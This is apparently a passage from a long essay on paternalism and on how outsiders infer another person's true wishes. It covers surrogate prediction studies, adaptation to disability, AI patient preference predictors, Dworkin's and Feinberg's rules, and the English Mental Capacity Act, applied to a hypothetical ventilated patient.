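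*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and identifies where the competing approaches disagree. Some economists infer what is good for a person by assuming that their true preferences stay the same across contexts. Others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices settle what is good for them. The driver's friend has to choose between the same two approaches when the driver's choices conflict.

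Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raise a more practical objection. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they argue that a planner would need to know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how the biases interact, what people already do to correct themselves, and how much people differ. Two errors may cancel out. A driver who underestimates his risk of crashing may also exaggerate how bad an injury would be, so correcting only one belief would make his decisions worse. In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), they add that behaviour can be reasonable even when it violates the consistency rules in economics textbooks.

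These difficulties remain if we ask what a person would agree to. In *Paternalism and Respect for Autonomy* (1990), Danny Scoccia argued that interference can be compatible with respect for someone's autonomy if they would consent to it when choosing rationally by their own values. But whether the driver would consent to a seat-belt law still depends on how much he minds wearing the belt.

Rizzo and Whitman's objection is stronger against a government than against a friend. A seat-belt law applies to millions of drivers, including some with a real horror of straps, and legislators can't interview them all. The intern has only one patient, and she can talk to him.

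### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

The simplest way to find out whether the driver has a hidden dislike is to ask him. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, his answer is just more behaviour, and we can infer his goals from it only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. We have good reason to assume this about a man with no motive to lie. If he says "I know, I should, I just never bother", as Dworkin says about himself, he has given us the evidence that, according to the unprovability objection, an outsider could never get.

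What people say about their values is weaker evidence when they are saying what others expect of them. Many people will tell a doctor that health matters more to them than food, and then order chips. The doctor can't assume that the statement shows what they really value and that ordering chips was a lapse. People's answers about their values can even change with the order of the questions.

The mathematician Leonard Savage described unusually carefully how he corrected himself. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain sum. Allais then offered him an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, and he preferred the chance of $2.5 million. Together, these choices broke the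 rules of rational choice that Savage had proposed.

Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each pair, the two gambles paid the same on tickets 12 to 100, so he decided only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, both pairs offered the same choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his second answer and said he had corrected an error.

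Savage's testimony is good evidence that his first answers conflicted with his wish to obey his own theory. Infante and colleagues doubt that it shows more. He settled the conflict by consulting his feelings about a third gamble, and somebody who trusted a different feeling could have settled it the other way. Volunteers given similar problems by psychologists disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who isn't committed to Savage's rules may therefore give the same first answers without making a mistake.

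Precommitment takes more effort than talk, so it can be better evidence. If the driver pays a mechanic to fit a device that stops the car from starting until he buckles up, he has shown that he regards his refusals as lapses. Odysseus did the same when he had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. But a commitment may also reflect how the person felt when making it. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour.

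It is fairer to ask whether the driver would regret his decision after learning the odds and adding up the trips, but before learning how things turned out, than to ask, as Dworkin does, whether he would regret it after being badly hurt in a crash. His answer before knowing the outcome would be evidence about his weights. Dworkin expects the injured driver to admit that fastening the belt was not so much trouble after all, but that regret would mostly be a reaction to the crash. Nearly anyone who loses a bet regrets it, however sensible it was, and a driver who never crashes may be pleased to have saved 83 hours.

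The driver's defence is harder to sustain across many choices. A dislike worth 47 cents a trip comes to $467 a year, and a dislike that strong should show in his other behaviour. He should be willing to pay a lot for a softer belt, complain about the straps in taxis and aeroplanes, and leave his belt off even when the warning chime sounds. If he wears belts cheerfully everywhere except in his own car, his defender can say that he dislikes only that belt. If he also buckles up in his own car whenever his mother is watching, the defender has to add another exception.

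Such observations can never refute a defender who is always willing to add another exception. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a man whose only goal is to do whatever he does can't make mistakes. But a defender who keeps adding exceptions is no longer describing a goal that anyone could care about or that could help the driver decide what to do tomorrow. If we assume that human goals usually carry over from one situation to another, each new exception makes the hidden dislike less likely. We get this assumption from our knowledge of people, since a preference for simpler explanations would not be enough to supply it.

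We can estimate roughly how much less likely a strong dislike becomes. Suppose a friend first thinks it equally likely that the driver strongly dislikes belts or merely doesn't bother with them. She then sees him wearing belts without complaint in other people's cars, which she thinks is ten times as likely if he merely doesn't bother. She should now be about 91 per cent sure that he merely doesn't bother. Someone who initially gave that explanation only a 10 per cent chance should reach about 53 per cent on the same evidence. Both become more confident in it, but how confident they become still depends heavily on their starting assumptions.

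Neither of them has proof, and whether they need it depends on what they want to do. Suppose the driver's hidden dislike of the strap, if he has one, is equivalent to losing 80 cents a trip. Making him wear the belt would then leave him 33 cents worse off per trip if he has the dislike and 47 cents better off if he doesn't. Counting only these gains and losses, a forced belt benefits him on average as long as the friend is more than about 42 per cent sure that he has no dislike. This leaves out any value in deciding for himself, which was the subject of Mill's second argument. Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. He also points out that a belt hardly interferes with driving, whereas a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a person's life.

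Most of this evidence is missing for Mr. R. He will die only once, so he has no record of similar choices, and if he gets what he asks for, he will never be able to regret it. He made no arrangement like Odysseus's. The intern has his old conversation with his wife and whatever he tells the intern now. She could ask him why waiting until the wedding would be worse than missing it. He may say that he can't bear for his children to watch a nurse clear his airway every few hours. That reason is his equivalent of the strap across the chest, and his not having mentioned it before is no reason to discount it. She can also check it, because if the nurse can do this while the children are out of the room and he still wants to die today, he must have some other reason.

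## How well outsiders judge what another person wants

Mr. R. can speak, so the intern can check her guesses by asking him. Researchers have mostly studied a harder task, in which a relative predicts a patient's choice without asking. Hospitals depend on such predictions when a patient has lost the capacity to decide. The relative then acts as a surrogate and, under the "substituted judgement" standard, should choose what the patient would have chosen.

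### Relatives who predict a patient's choices

In a typical study, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient and ask which treatments he would want. Separately, they ask a surrogate, such as his wife or daughter, to predict his answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, with 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired answers, and found that surrogates predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient would need to stay alive (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*), so surrogates may do better or worse on smaller decisions.

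Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed three decades of studies that included dementia and found that surrogates predicted the other person's wishes with a median accuracy of 71 per cent. About half of the reported rates lay between 64 and 75 per cent, but individual studies ranged more widely. One study of 60 pairs averaged 39 per cent, while another of 401 pairs averaged about 75 per cent. These accuracy rates count both wrong predictions and unsure answers as failures. In a study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates predicted wrongly in 12 to 22 per cent of cases and were unsure in another 11 to 16 per cent. The difference matters because a wife who admits that she doesn't know what her husband wants is less likely to override him on the basis of a false belief.

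The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. In one study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care with the patient in detail had 89 per cent higher odds of predicting correctly. In the study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less unsure but did not reduce how often they were wrong. A vague conversation ("I wouldn't want to be a vegetable") may give a surrogate confidence without much information. Mr. R.'s conversation with his wife was unusually specific because he was talking about the same injury he later suffered.

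Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss people aged fifty or over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80 per cent felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35 to 81 per cent depending on the question. Respondents predicted how important 11 things would be to their partner at the end of life, such as staying mentally aware or not dying alone. On average, they matched the partner's exact rating on 5.1 of the 11. When a prediction only had to fall on the correct side of "important" or "not important", they got 8.6 right. Confident people predicted better than unconfident ones, so confidence is some evidence of knowledge, but respondents were far more confident than their results justified.

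Surrogates can also score highly because most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four choices about stroke treatment, and the surrogates correctly predicted 76.5 per cent of the patients' answers. They were right 96 per cent of the time in the first scenario, but 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug on offer, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right more often.

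Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often patients and surrogates would agree if their answers were unrelated but each group kept its actual shares of "yes" and "no". In the first scenario it was 95.1 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, about joining a trial whose design changes as results come in, kappa was −0.02. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* asserts that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. That goes too far, because one of the dementia studies, with 64 pairs, found moderate to good agreement on a measure that easy questions don't inflate. But we can't conclude much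 from an accuracy of 68 per cent without knowing how well a stranger would have done.

### When the patient's own answer is the benchmark

An unconscious patient cannot say what he wants now, so these studies use what he said about an imaginary illness while he was well. That answer may be a poor guide to what he would want when ill. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found 10 in which at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. The changes followed passing influences such as mood, current health and how well patients understood their prognosis. An earlier review, summarised in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found more stable preferences, with about 30 per cent of patients changing their minds.

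When patients' own answers waver, relatives judged against those answers look less accurate than they are. Suppose each patient has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but sometimes strays from it at random, so that he gives the same answer twice only 80 per cent of the time. Each answer then matches his settled view about 89 per cent of the time, so a wife who knew that view perfectly would score 89 per cent. A wife who scored 68 per cent would have judged his settled view correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Random wavering on this scale would therefore explain only a small part of the relatives' errors.

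The researchers count the patient's answer as correct by definition, so if a wife understood her husband better than he understood himself, her answer would still be scored as wrong whenever it differed from his. These studies can therefore show that outsiders often fail to predict what someone will say, but not how often an outsider is right when the two disagree about what the person's deeper goals require. The intern claims to be right about Mr. R. in this kind of disagreement.

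Some surrogates decide by the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict what the patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they would do this. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Real decisions may therefore follow patients' wishes less closely than the prediction studies suggest.

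### Seeing one's own values in other people

When relatives predict wrongly, they often err towards what they would want for themselves. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that surrogates' predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than the patients'. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes partners who believed they should follow each other's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It adds that some errors may come from different attitudes to risk. A cautious wife might know exactly how much her husband fears disability and still misjudge what chance of it he would accept.

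Projection can be useful because couples tend to resemble each other. A wife with nothing else to go on may do better by assuming that her husband shares her wishes than by guessing at random. Projection fails where patients and relatives differ systematically. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, a study of 218 patients and their relatives, 88 per cent of patients but 65 per cent of relatives prioritised independence in daily life. Living longer was a priority for 37 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of relatives. It is unclear whether the relatives were predicting the patients' values or giving their own, so the study shows how far the two sides' priorities can differ rather than how well relatives predict.

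Projection also affects judgements about who a person really is, which matters for any argument that appeals to a true self. In the first of three experiments in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, 2014), participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse. They were more likely to say that the true self had emerged when the change was good. The second experiment used changes that political liberals and conservatives would judge differently, and each group tended to attribute the behaviour it approved of to the true self.

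The third experiment tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with considered beliefs. One version described Mark as a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. The other described him as believing that homosexuality is acceptable but having negative feelings about same-sex couples. People's own values again influenced whether they called his belief or his feeling his true self. If they always took feelings to be deeper than beliefs, they would have sided with Mark's feelings in both versions.

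Invented characters like Mark have no true self, so the experiments can show that people are biased but not how often they are wrong. Someone who assumes that a person's good side is their true self will be right about people whose deepest values are good. But the bias means the intern should distrust her sense that the loving father is the real Mr. R. and the despairing patient is not. She would probably feel this even if she knew nothing about him, because she admires devotion to one's children. His old conversation with his wife is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the intern admires.

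In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels ran an experiment in which some participants decided which options another participant would have. The options were sums of money payable at different times, so an impatient chooser could take less money sooner. The participants in control often removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit.

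Ambuehl and colleagues found that people who restricted others' choices acted as if to bring those choices into line with their own ideals. They did not seem to be protecting others from weaknesses they knew in themselves, as a man who always takes the quick money and regrets it might do by removing that option. They also removed impatient options when every payment lay in the future, where the lure of immediate cash could not explain an impatient choice. Economists who try to identify mistakes would usually have no grounds to interfere in such cases. The sums were small and the choosers were strangers, so a wife at a bedside may behave differently, but participants' decisions in the laboratory did predict their support for real paternalistic policies.

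### Imagining life with a disability

The person choosing can also be wrong about what their future will be like. Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 233 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of people who had such injuries said they were. Of the staff, 17 per cent expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 per cent of the injured people reported having one.

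Such surveys include only people who survived and are willing to talk, so they leave out anyone who refused treatment and died. Respondents may also have lowered their standard for a good life. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) reduced the second problem in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by asking people about their current mood. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers that prompted them to record how they felt. The two groups' moods hardly differed, but the healthy people thought they would be much less happy on dialysis. The patients, in turn, overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never fallen ill.

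Part of the explanation is that people who imagine an injury focus on what they would lose. A man who pictures himself paralysed thinks about no longer being able to ride, and forgets that he would still spend much of the day talking, reading and arguing with his children. People also underestimate how far they will adapt. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as equal to or worse than death. Those who were only imagining the tube may have made the same mistake as the emergency staff.

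Having lived with a condition doesn't guarantee that someone will judge it accurately either. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy as worse than the current patients did. The ratings don't show whether living with a colostomy makes people rate it too favorably or living without one makes them forget what it was like.

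These studies give the intern a reason to think that Mr. R. is underestimating his future, because he has spent only days on a ventilator, but they don't prove that he is. Eight per cent of Gerhart's injured group did not say they were glad to be alive, and nobody can tell in the first week whether he will be one of them. He may also predict his future mood correctly and still not want that life for another reason, such as being unable to hold his children.

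### Whether people later approve

People who misjudge their future might later be grateful that someone stopped them. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you theory" of involuntary psychiatric treatment, under which a patient who recovers should be able to appreciate the treatment forced on them. In *Outcomes of Involuntary Hospital Admission* (2006), Christina Katsakou and Stefan Priebe reviewed later studies that asked such patients for their views. They found that between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

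The largest of the later studies is *Patients' Views of Involuntary Hospital Admission After 1 and 3 Months* (2010), in which Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 patients in 11 European countries. After a month, 55 per cent of those who could still be interviewed thought their admission had been right, and after three months 63 per cent did. At three months, approval ranged from 46 per cent in one country to 86 per cent in another. In a separate English study, only 40 per cent approved after a year. By then the researchers could reach about a quarter of their original 1,570 patients, and people who resented the hospital may have been less willing to talk to them.

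A person who later agrees that an intervention was needed may still object to how it was carried out. William Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed patients soon after admission and again after discharge. About half of those who had denied needing hospital later said that they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced did not become grateful for the experience or change their minds about how others had treated them.

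Dax Cowart, a Texan, was blinded and severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. He repeatedly asked to die, but his doctors treated him anyway. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was glad to be alive, but he still maintained that the doctors had been wrong to override him. If a survey measured only his happiness, his case would count as a success for paternalism.

Even sincere approval of an intervention is weak evidence that it served the person's original goals if the intervention produced the approval. A woman of twenty might want to enter a convent and be stopped by her parents. Ten years later, she has a husband and two children and thanks her parents. If she had entered, she might instead have become a devout nun who thanked God that her parents had failed. Either life would have given her values that led her to approve of it, so her thanks don't show that staying out was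 the better choice by the goals she had at twenty.

Patients' later approval is also weak evidence that detaining them was right if wrongly detained patients approve nearly as often. Suppose 63 per cent of patients whom doctors rightly detained later approve, and so do 50 per cent of those wrongly detained, because both groups learned in treatment to see their refusal as a symptom. If we began by thinking a particular detention equally likely to be right or wrong, the patient's approval should make us only 56 per cent confident that it was right. Approval would be strong evidence if hardly any wrongly detained patients approved. So we need to know how often people approve of mistaken interventions, and surveys of patients seldom measure this.

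A person's later approval of an intervention counts for more when the intervention restored their earlier outlook. If a feverish man pulls out his drip, a nurse replaces it, and the next day he thanks her for reasons he would have given the week before, the drip probably did not create those reasons. Later approval also counts for more if people who recovered without being forced agree. If Mr. R. is alive in two years and says the hospital was right, the intern should ask why. If he answers, "I saw my son get married," he is appealing to something he valued before the accident. He may be just as sincere if he says, "I've become someone who doesn't mind being looked after," but he acquired that value because she refused him.

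### Predictors built from a person's records

Because relatives predict patients' wishes poorly, some bioethicists have proposed using a computer to help. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the idea of a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and treatment wishes. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what that patient would want. Critics replied that even an accurate estimate would not respect the patient, because it would rest on other people's values and might miss the patient's own reasons.

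*A personalized patient preference predictor* responds to this criticism by proposing a tool usually called the P4. Developers would take a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from vast numbers of examples, and train it further on material by or about one patient, such as emails or medical records. The model would then predict that patient's choices. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the P4's proponents had still not completed and tested a prototype of their own.

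*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first working predictor to use machine learning. It was built from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, and its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, about the same as a typical relative's. But the model learned from a population survey rather than from anyone's letters or messages, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether personal records would help. As with the stroke scenarios, its accuracy also has to be compared with that of a simple guess. Meier and colleagues found that 63 per cent of their Swiss respondents wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 63 per cent of the time.

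Earp and colleagues also cite a language model that used interviews with individuals to predict their attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy. In the original study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed each person for about two hours. The model then matched roughly 69 per cent of the person's survey answers, while people matched their own answers about 81 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later. The 85 per cent is the first figure divided by the second. This adjustment is fair, since a predictor shouldn't have to match people's answers more consistently than they do themselves, but the unadjusted 69 per cent is again close to a relative's accuracy. Most of the questions also came from a general social survey, and someone's opinions on public spending may be easier to infer than their attitude to being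 put on a ventilator.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a personalised predictor could add much. If a patient's records contain real evidence of what he wanted, people can read it for themselves, in context. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. This argument is convincing when the evidence is a single clear email about ventilators, but less so when it is scattered across thousands of messages that mean little individually and that no relative has time to read. Only testing can show whether a model could combine such evidence reliably.

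These predictions are hard to test for the same reasons that relatives' predictions are. Earp and colleagues would compare them with healthy people's answers to imaginary cases and, where possible, with what patients said shortly before losing capacity and after regaining it. They add that a recovered patient may not give the answer he would have given before his illness, which is the convent problem again. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes "a race toward increasingly complex models", driven by the assumption that more data will bring predictions closer to patients' unknown preferences, but more data can't help if the patient never formed a preference.

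### Inferring motives from computer use

Predictors of treatment choices estimate what a person would pick. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer why people do what they do, including when their behaviour works against their goals. One of their examples is a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. A system that only repeated her past choices would keep doing her homework.

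The system takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days and has a language model turn them into plain descriptions, such as "asked for a more theoretical draft, then called it pretentious". The model groups descriptions that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. One description can support several motives. The model then groups the motives from different days in the same way to find those that recur. From the remark about the draft and others like it, the model might infer that a writer wants to seem sophisticated but fears being hard to understand.

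Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. Half the statements came from this system and half from an older one that mostly reports facts. The new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the old ones averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the old ones 1.72. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

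In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed for their own tasks. Proposals that drew on the inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals that used only facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

People's ratings of statements about themselves are an uncertain measure of whether those statements are true. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality sketches, and the students rated their accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average. Every student had received the same text. The statements from Zhao and colleagues' system are more specific than Forer's, but a better test would mix in statements inferred from somebody else's screen and see whether participants could tell which were about them. One participant said reading hers was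 like looking in a mirror "and finally understanding". She may have recognised a motive she already had, or the description may have changed how she saw herself.

The system also made mistakes that a human observer might make. It observed one student only during her spring break, and its conclusions about her didn't fit the rest of her life. It described another participant's cooking with friends as a problem because it was in tension with his research. He briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, then decided that the tension was real but that nothing was wrong with it. The system had identified two goals that competed for his time, but it had added its own judgment about which should give way.

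## The presumption of rational capacity and what rebuts it

Outsiders misjudge other people's wishes so often that the intern's confidence about Mr. R. is weak evidence by itself. The presumption of rational capacity also puts the burden of proof on her, so Mr. R. doesn't have to show that he can decide about the ventilator.

### Why adults get the benefit of the doubt

The presumption rests partly on Mill's argument that people know their own lives better than outsiders do. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Mill adds that authorities have to work from general rules, which may be wrong or may not fit the particular person. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Mill credited everyone with the psychology of a middle-aged man who has settled desires and knows what satisfies them. In the research on dialysis and spinal injury, healthy people badly misjudged how they would feel, which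 supports Hart. But the research on relatives supports Mill, because even the people who knew the patients best mispredicted about a third of their answers.

Mill himself made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him in the distant future. He trusted a person's judgement most when it rested on actual experience, especially present experience. This counts against relying on Mr. R.'s old conversation with his wife, since he was only imagining paralysis then. It also gives some reason to worry about his present request, because he has had only a few days' experience of the ventilator and no later experience could correct his decision.

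Respect is a separate ground for the presumption. Kopelman (2004) notes in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism* that people also value planning their own lives for its own sake. Proof that someone chooses badly doesn't defeat a presumption based on respect. A man whose last three businesses failed may be a poor judge of businesses, but he is still entitled to invest his savings in a fourth. To rebut the presumption, his critic would have to show that he isn't really deciding, perhaps because he is delirious.

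The presumption also protects people from those with power over them. Dworkin expects rational people to limit what lawmakers may do for their good, because they know about lawmakers' "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity". He gives the history of American drug laws as an example. Kindness can distort judgement too. *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), a case summary by the London barristers' group 39 Essex Chambers, quotes the English judge Mr Justice Baker's warning that anyone who helps a vulnerable adult, including a judge, may feel drawn to the more protective outcome and so fail to assess the person's capacity objectively.

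Kopelman's account of Dax Cowart, a Texan burn patient who asked to die, shows how this can happen. When he reached hospital he was disoriented and hallucinating, so his doctors had good reason to treat him despite his protests. Over the following months he became articulate and consistently refused treatment, and two psychiatrists found that he had capacity. The burn unit still went on treating him without a court hearing. His doctors also expected him to regain some sight and the use of his hands, but Cowart predicted his lasting limitations more accurately.

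### Dworkin's two rules

Dworkin ended his 1972 essay with two rules for laws that restrict people for their own good. The first places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. They must raise the question and bring convincing evidence of what the harm is and how likely it is. Citizens don't have to show that the way they live is safe, as a drug company must for a new drug. Dworkin adapts a maxim about criminal trials to say that it is better for two men to ruin themselves than for one man to lose his liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this makes an unjust restriction at least twice as bad as a preventable ruin, so the authorities should be more than two-thirds sure before they act. Dworkin probably didn't mean to set an exact figure.

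The second rule is that society must use the least restrictive alternative. If it can achieve its aim without restricting anyone's liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. If Mr. R. wants to die because he can't bear to have his children watch a nurse clear his airway, the hospital should change the visiting arrangements before it considers refusing his request. Kopelman adds that the interference must be likely to work.

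### Feinberg's patient and drug X

Some choices are so harmful that most people would want to check them before applying the presumption. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg imagines a patient, Richard Roe, who asks his doctor to prescribe drug X. The doctor refuses because the drug will harm Roe, and Feinberg considers three replies Roe might give.

If Roe says that the drug is harmless, the state backs the doctor, because whether the drug is harmful is a question of medical fact. If Roe took it, he would be swallowing a harmful substance, which he hadn't chosen to do.

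Roe might instead say that he wants the harm. He has the facts right, but people who injure themselves for the sake of the injury seldom choose fully voluntarily. Feinberg thinks we may presume that Roe's choice isn't fully voluntary either, and stop him while someone checks. If nobody finds derangement, severe depression or anything similar, and Roe convinces an impartial panel that his choice is voluntary, the state must leave him alone.

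Or Roe might say that the pleasure is worth the risk, which Feinberg finds the most troublesome case. Roe may have decided after careful thought that he prefers a short life of intense pleasure, and a state that could declare his philosophy sick would sooner or later misuse that power. But if the drug gives an hour's mild euphoria followed by a violently painful death, Feinberg would again presume that the choice isn't voluntary. He wouldn't presume this if the drug raised the risk of lung cancer after thirty years, as smoking does, because many normal people knowingly accept such risks. He would let the state warn smokers constantly and perhaps tax them, but not ban smoking.

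Feinberg's presumption is the opposite of the presumption of capacity. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force, and the man stays restrained until evidence shows that he is calm, competent and free. The two presumptions are compatible as long as Feinberg's justifies only a check. Feinberg insists that the hearing should establish "whether the choice really is his", not whether the choice is wise.

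The danger is that if no evidence could satisfy the panel, the check would amount to a ban, which Feinberg did not want. He calls it an "unlikely event" that the man who wants to harm himself would convince the panel. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's later and firmer opposition to criminal laws that protect people from their own sufficiently voluntary choices.

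### Inferring incapacity from the choice

A doctor reasons in a circle if he concludes that a patient lacks capacity because nobody in his right mind would refuse the treatment, and then dismisses the refusal because the patient lacks capacity. If doctors could reason this way, the presumption of capacity would protect only patients who agree with them, who don't need its protection.

The intern could make the same mistake with Mr. R.'s own goals. She might think that a man so devoted to his family would never ask to die unless something had disturbed his mind. If he answers that his priorities have changed, and she treats this as another symptom, nothing he could say would count in his favour.

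A strange choice can still be a reason to investigate. Kopelman allows others to doubt a person's autonomy when a choice is wildly out of keeping with the person's established life goals. But the investigation has to look for evidence besides the choice itself. An assessor can ask Mr. R. to explain what will happen if staff disconnect the ventilator and what will happen if they don't. She can check whether he gives the same reasons on Thursday as on Monday, whether he is confused about other things, and whether a fever or a drug might explain his state of mind. If all of this is reassuring, her only remaining reason for doubt is the wish to die that prompted the investigation.

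### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help him, or merely because his decision is unwise. The word "merely" leaves room for an unwise decision to prompt an assessment.

A person can make a decision if he can do four things:

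- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding
- retain the information, even if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

A person understands enough if he can follow a simple explanation with pictures, and a paralysed man could communicate by blinking. Someone who lacks any one of the four abilities is unable to decide, but he lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain. A man who can't weigh a decision because his brother has bullied him into silence therefore doesn't lack capacity under the Act. Lack of capacity must be proved on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not, a lower standard than the two-thirds that Dworkin's maxim suggests.

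A person may also lack capacity for one decision and have it for another, and the loss may be temporary (*Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*).

An assessor should ask first whether a person is unable to make the decision, and then whether a mental illness causes that inability. The Supreme Court confirmed this order in 2021, in *A Local Authority v JB*. In the judgment that 39 Essex Chambers summarises, the judge cites a Court of Appeal warning against starting with the diagnosis. An assessor who starts there can easily find that a patient is ill and unable to decide without establishing that the illness causes the inability.

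If a person lacks capacity, others must act in his best interests. They must consider his past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would probably influence him if he had capacity, and whether he is likely to regain it. Where practicable, they must consult his carers and anyone he has named. They must also consider whether something less restrictive would work equally well, which is a weaker duty than Dworkin's rule. The person's deep goals can therefore count against his present choice, but only after someone has established that he lacks capacity. What Mr. R. told his wife two years ago would be important evidence if he were delirious. While he has capacity, the Act gives his doctors no power to enforce it against him.

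Amendments up to April 2026 left these rules in place. Parliament passed a new scheme in 2019 for authorising the confinement of people who lack capacity, but most of it was not yet in force in April 2026.

### C, who refused dialysis

The 2015 case of *King's College Hospital v C and V* was a hard test of the unwise-decision rule. C had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt. Dialysis would probably save her life, though there was a growing chance she would need it permanently. She refused it, and her two elder daughters supported her. Two psychiatrists who examined her for the hospital thought she lacked capacity. An independent expert disagreed, but Mr Justice MacDonald gave the expert's evidence little weight because the report had serious flaws.

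The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, but argued that she couldn't use or weigh her good prognosis because she didn't believe in it. MacDonald found that she acknowledged it but other things mattered more to her. She feared lifelong treatment and disability, growing old, having fewer possessions and losing what she called her "sparkle". Morr & Co's *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and Anor* quotes MacDonald's description of a life that had revolved around looks, men, possessions and "living the high life".

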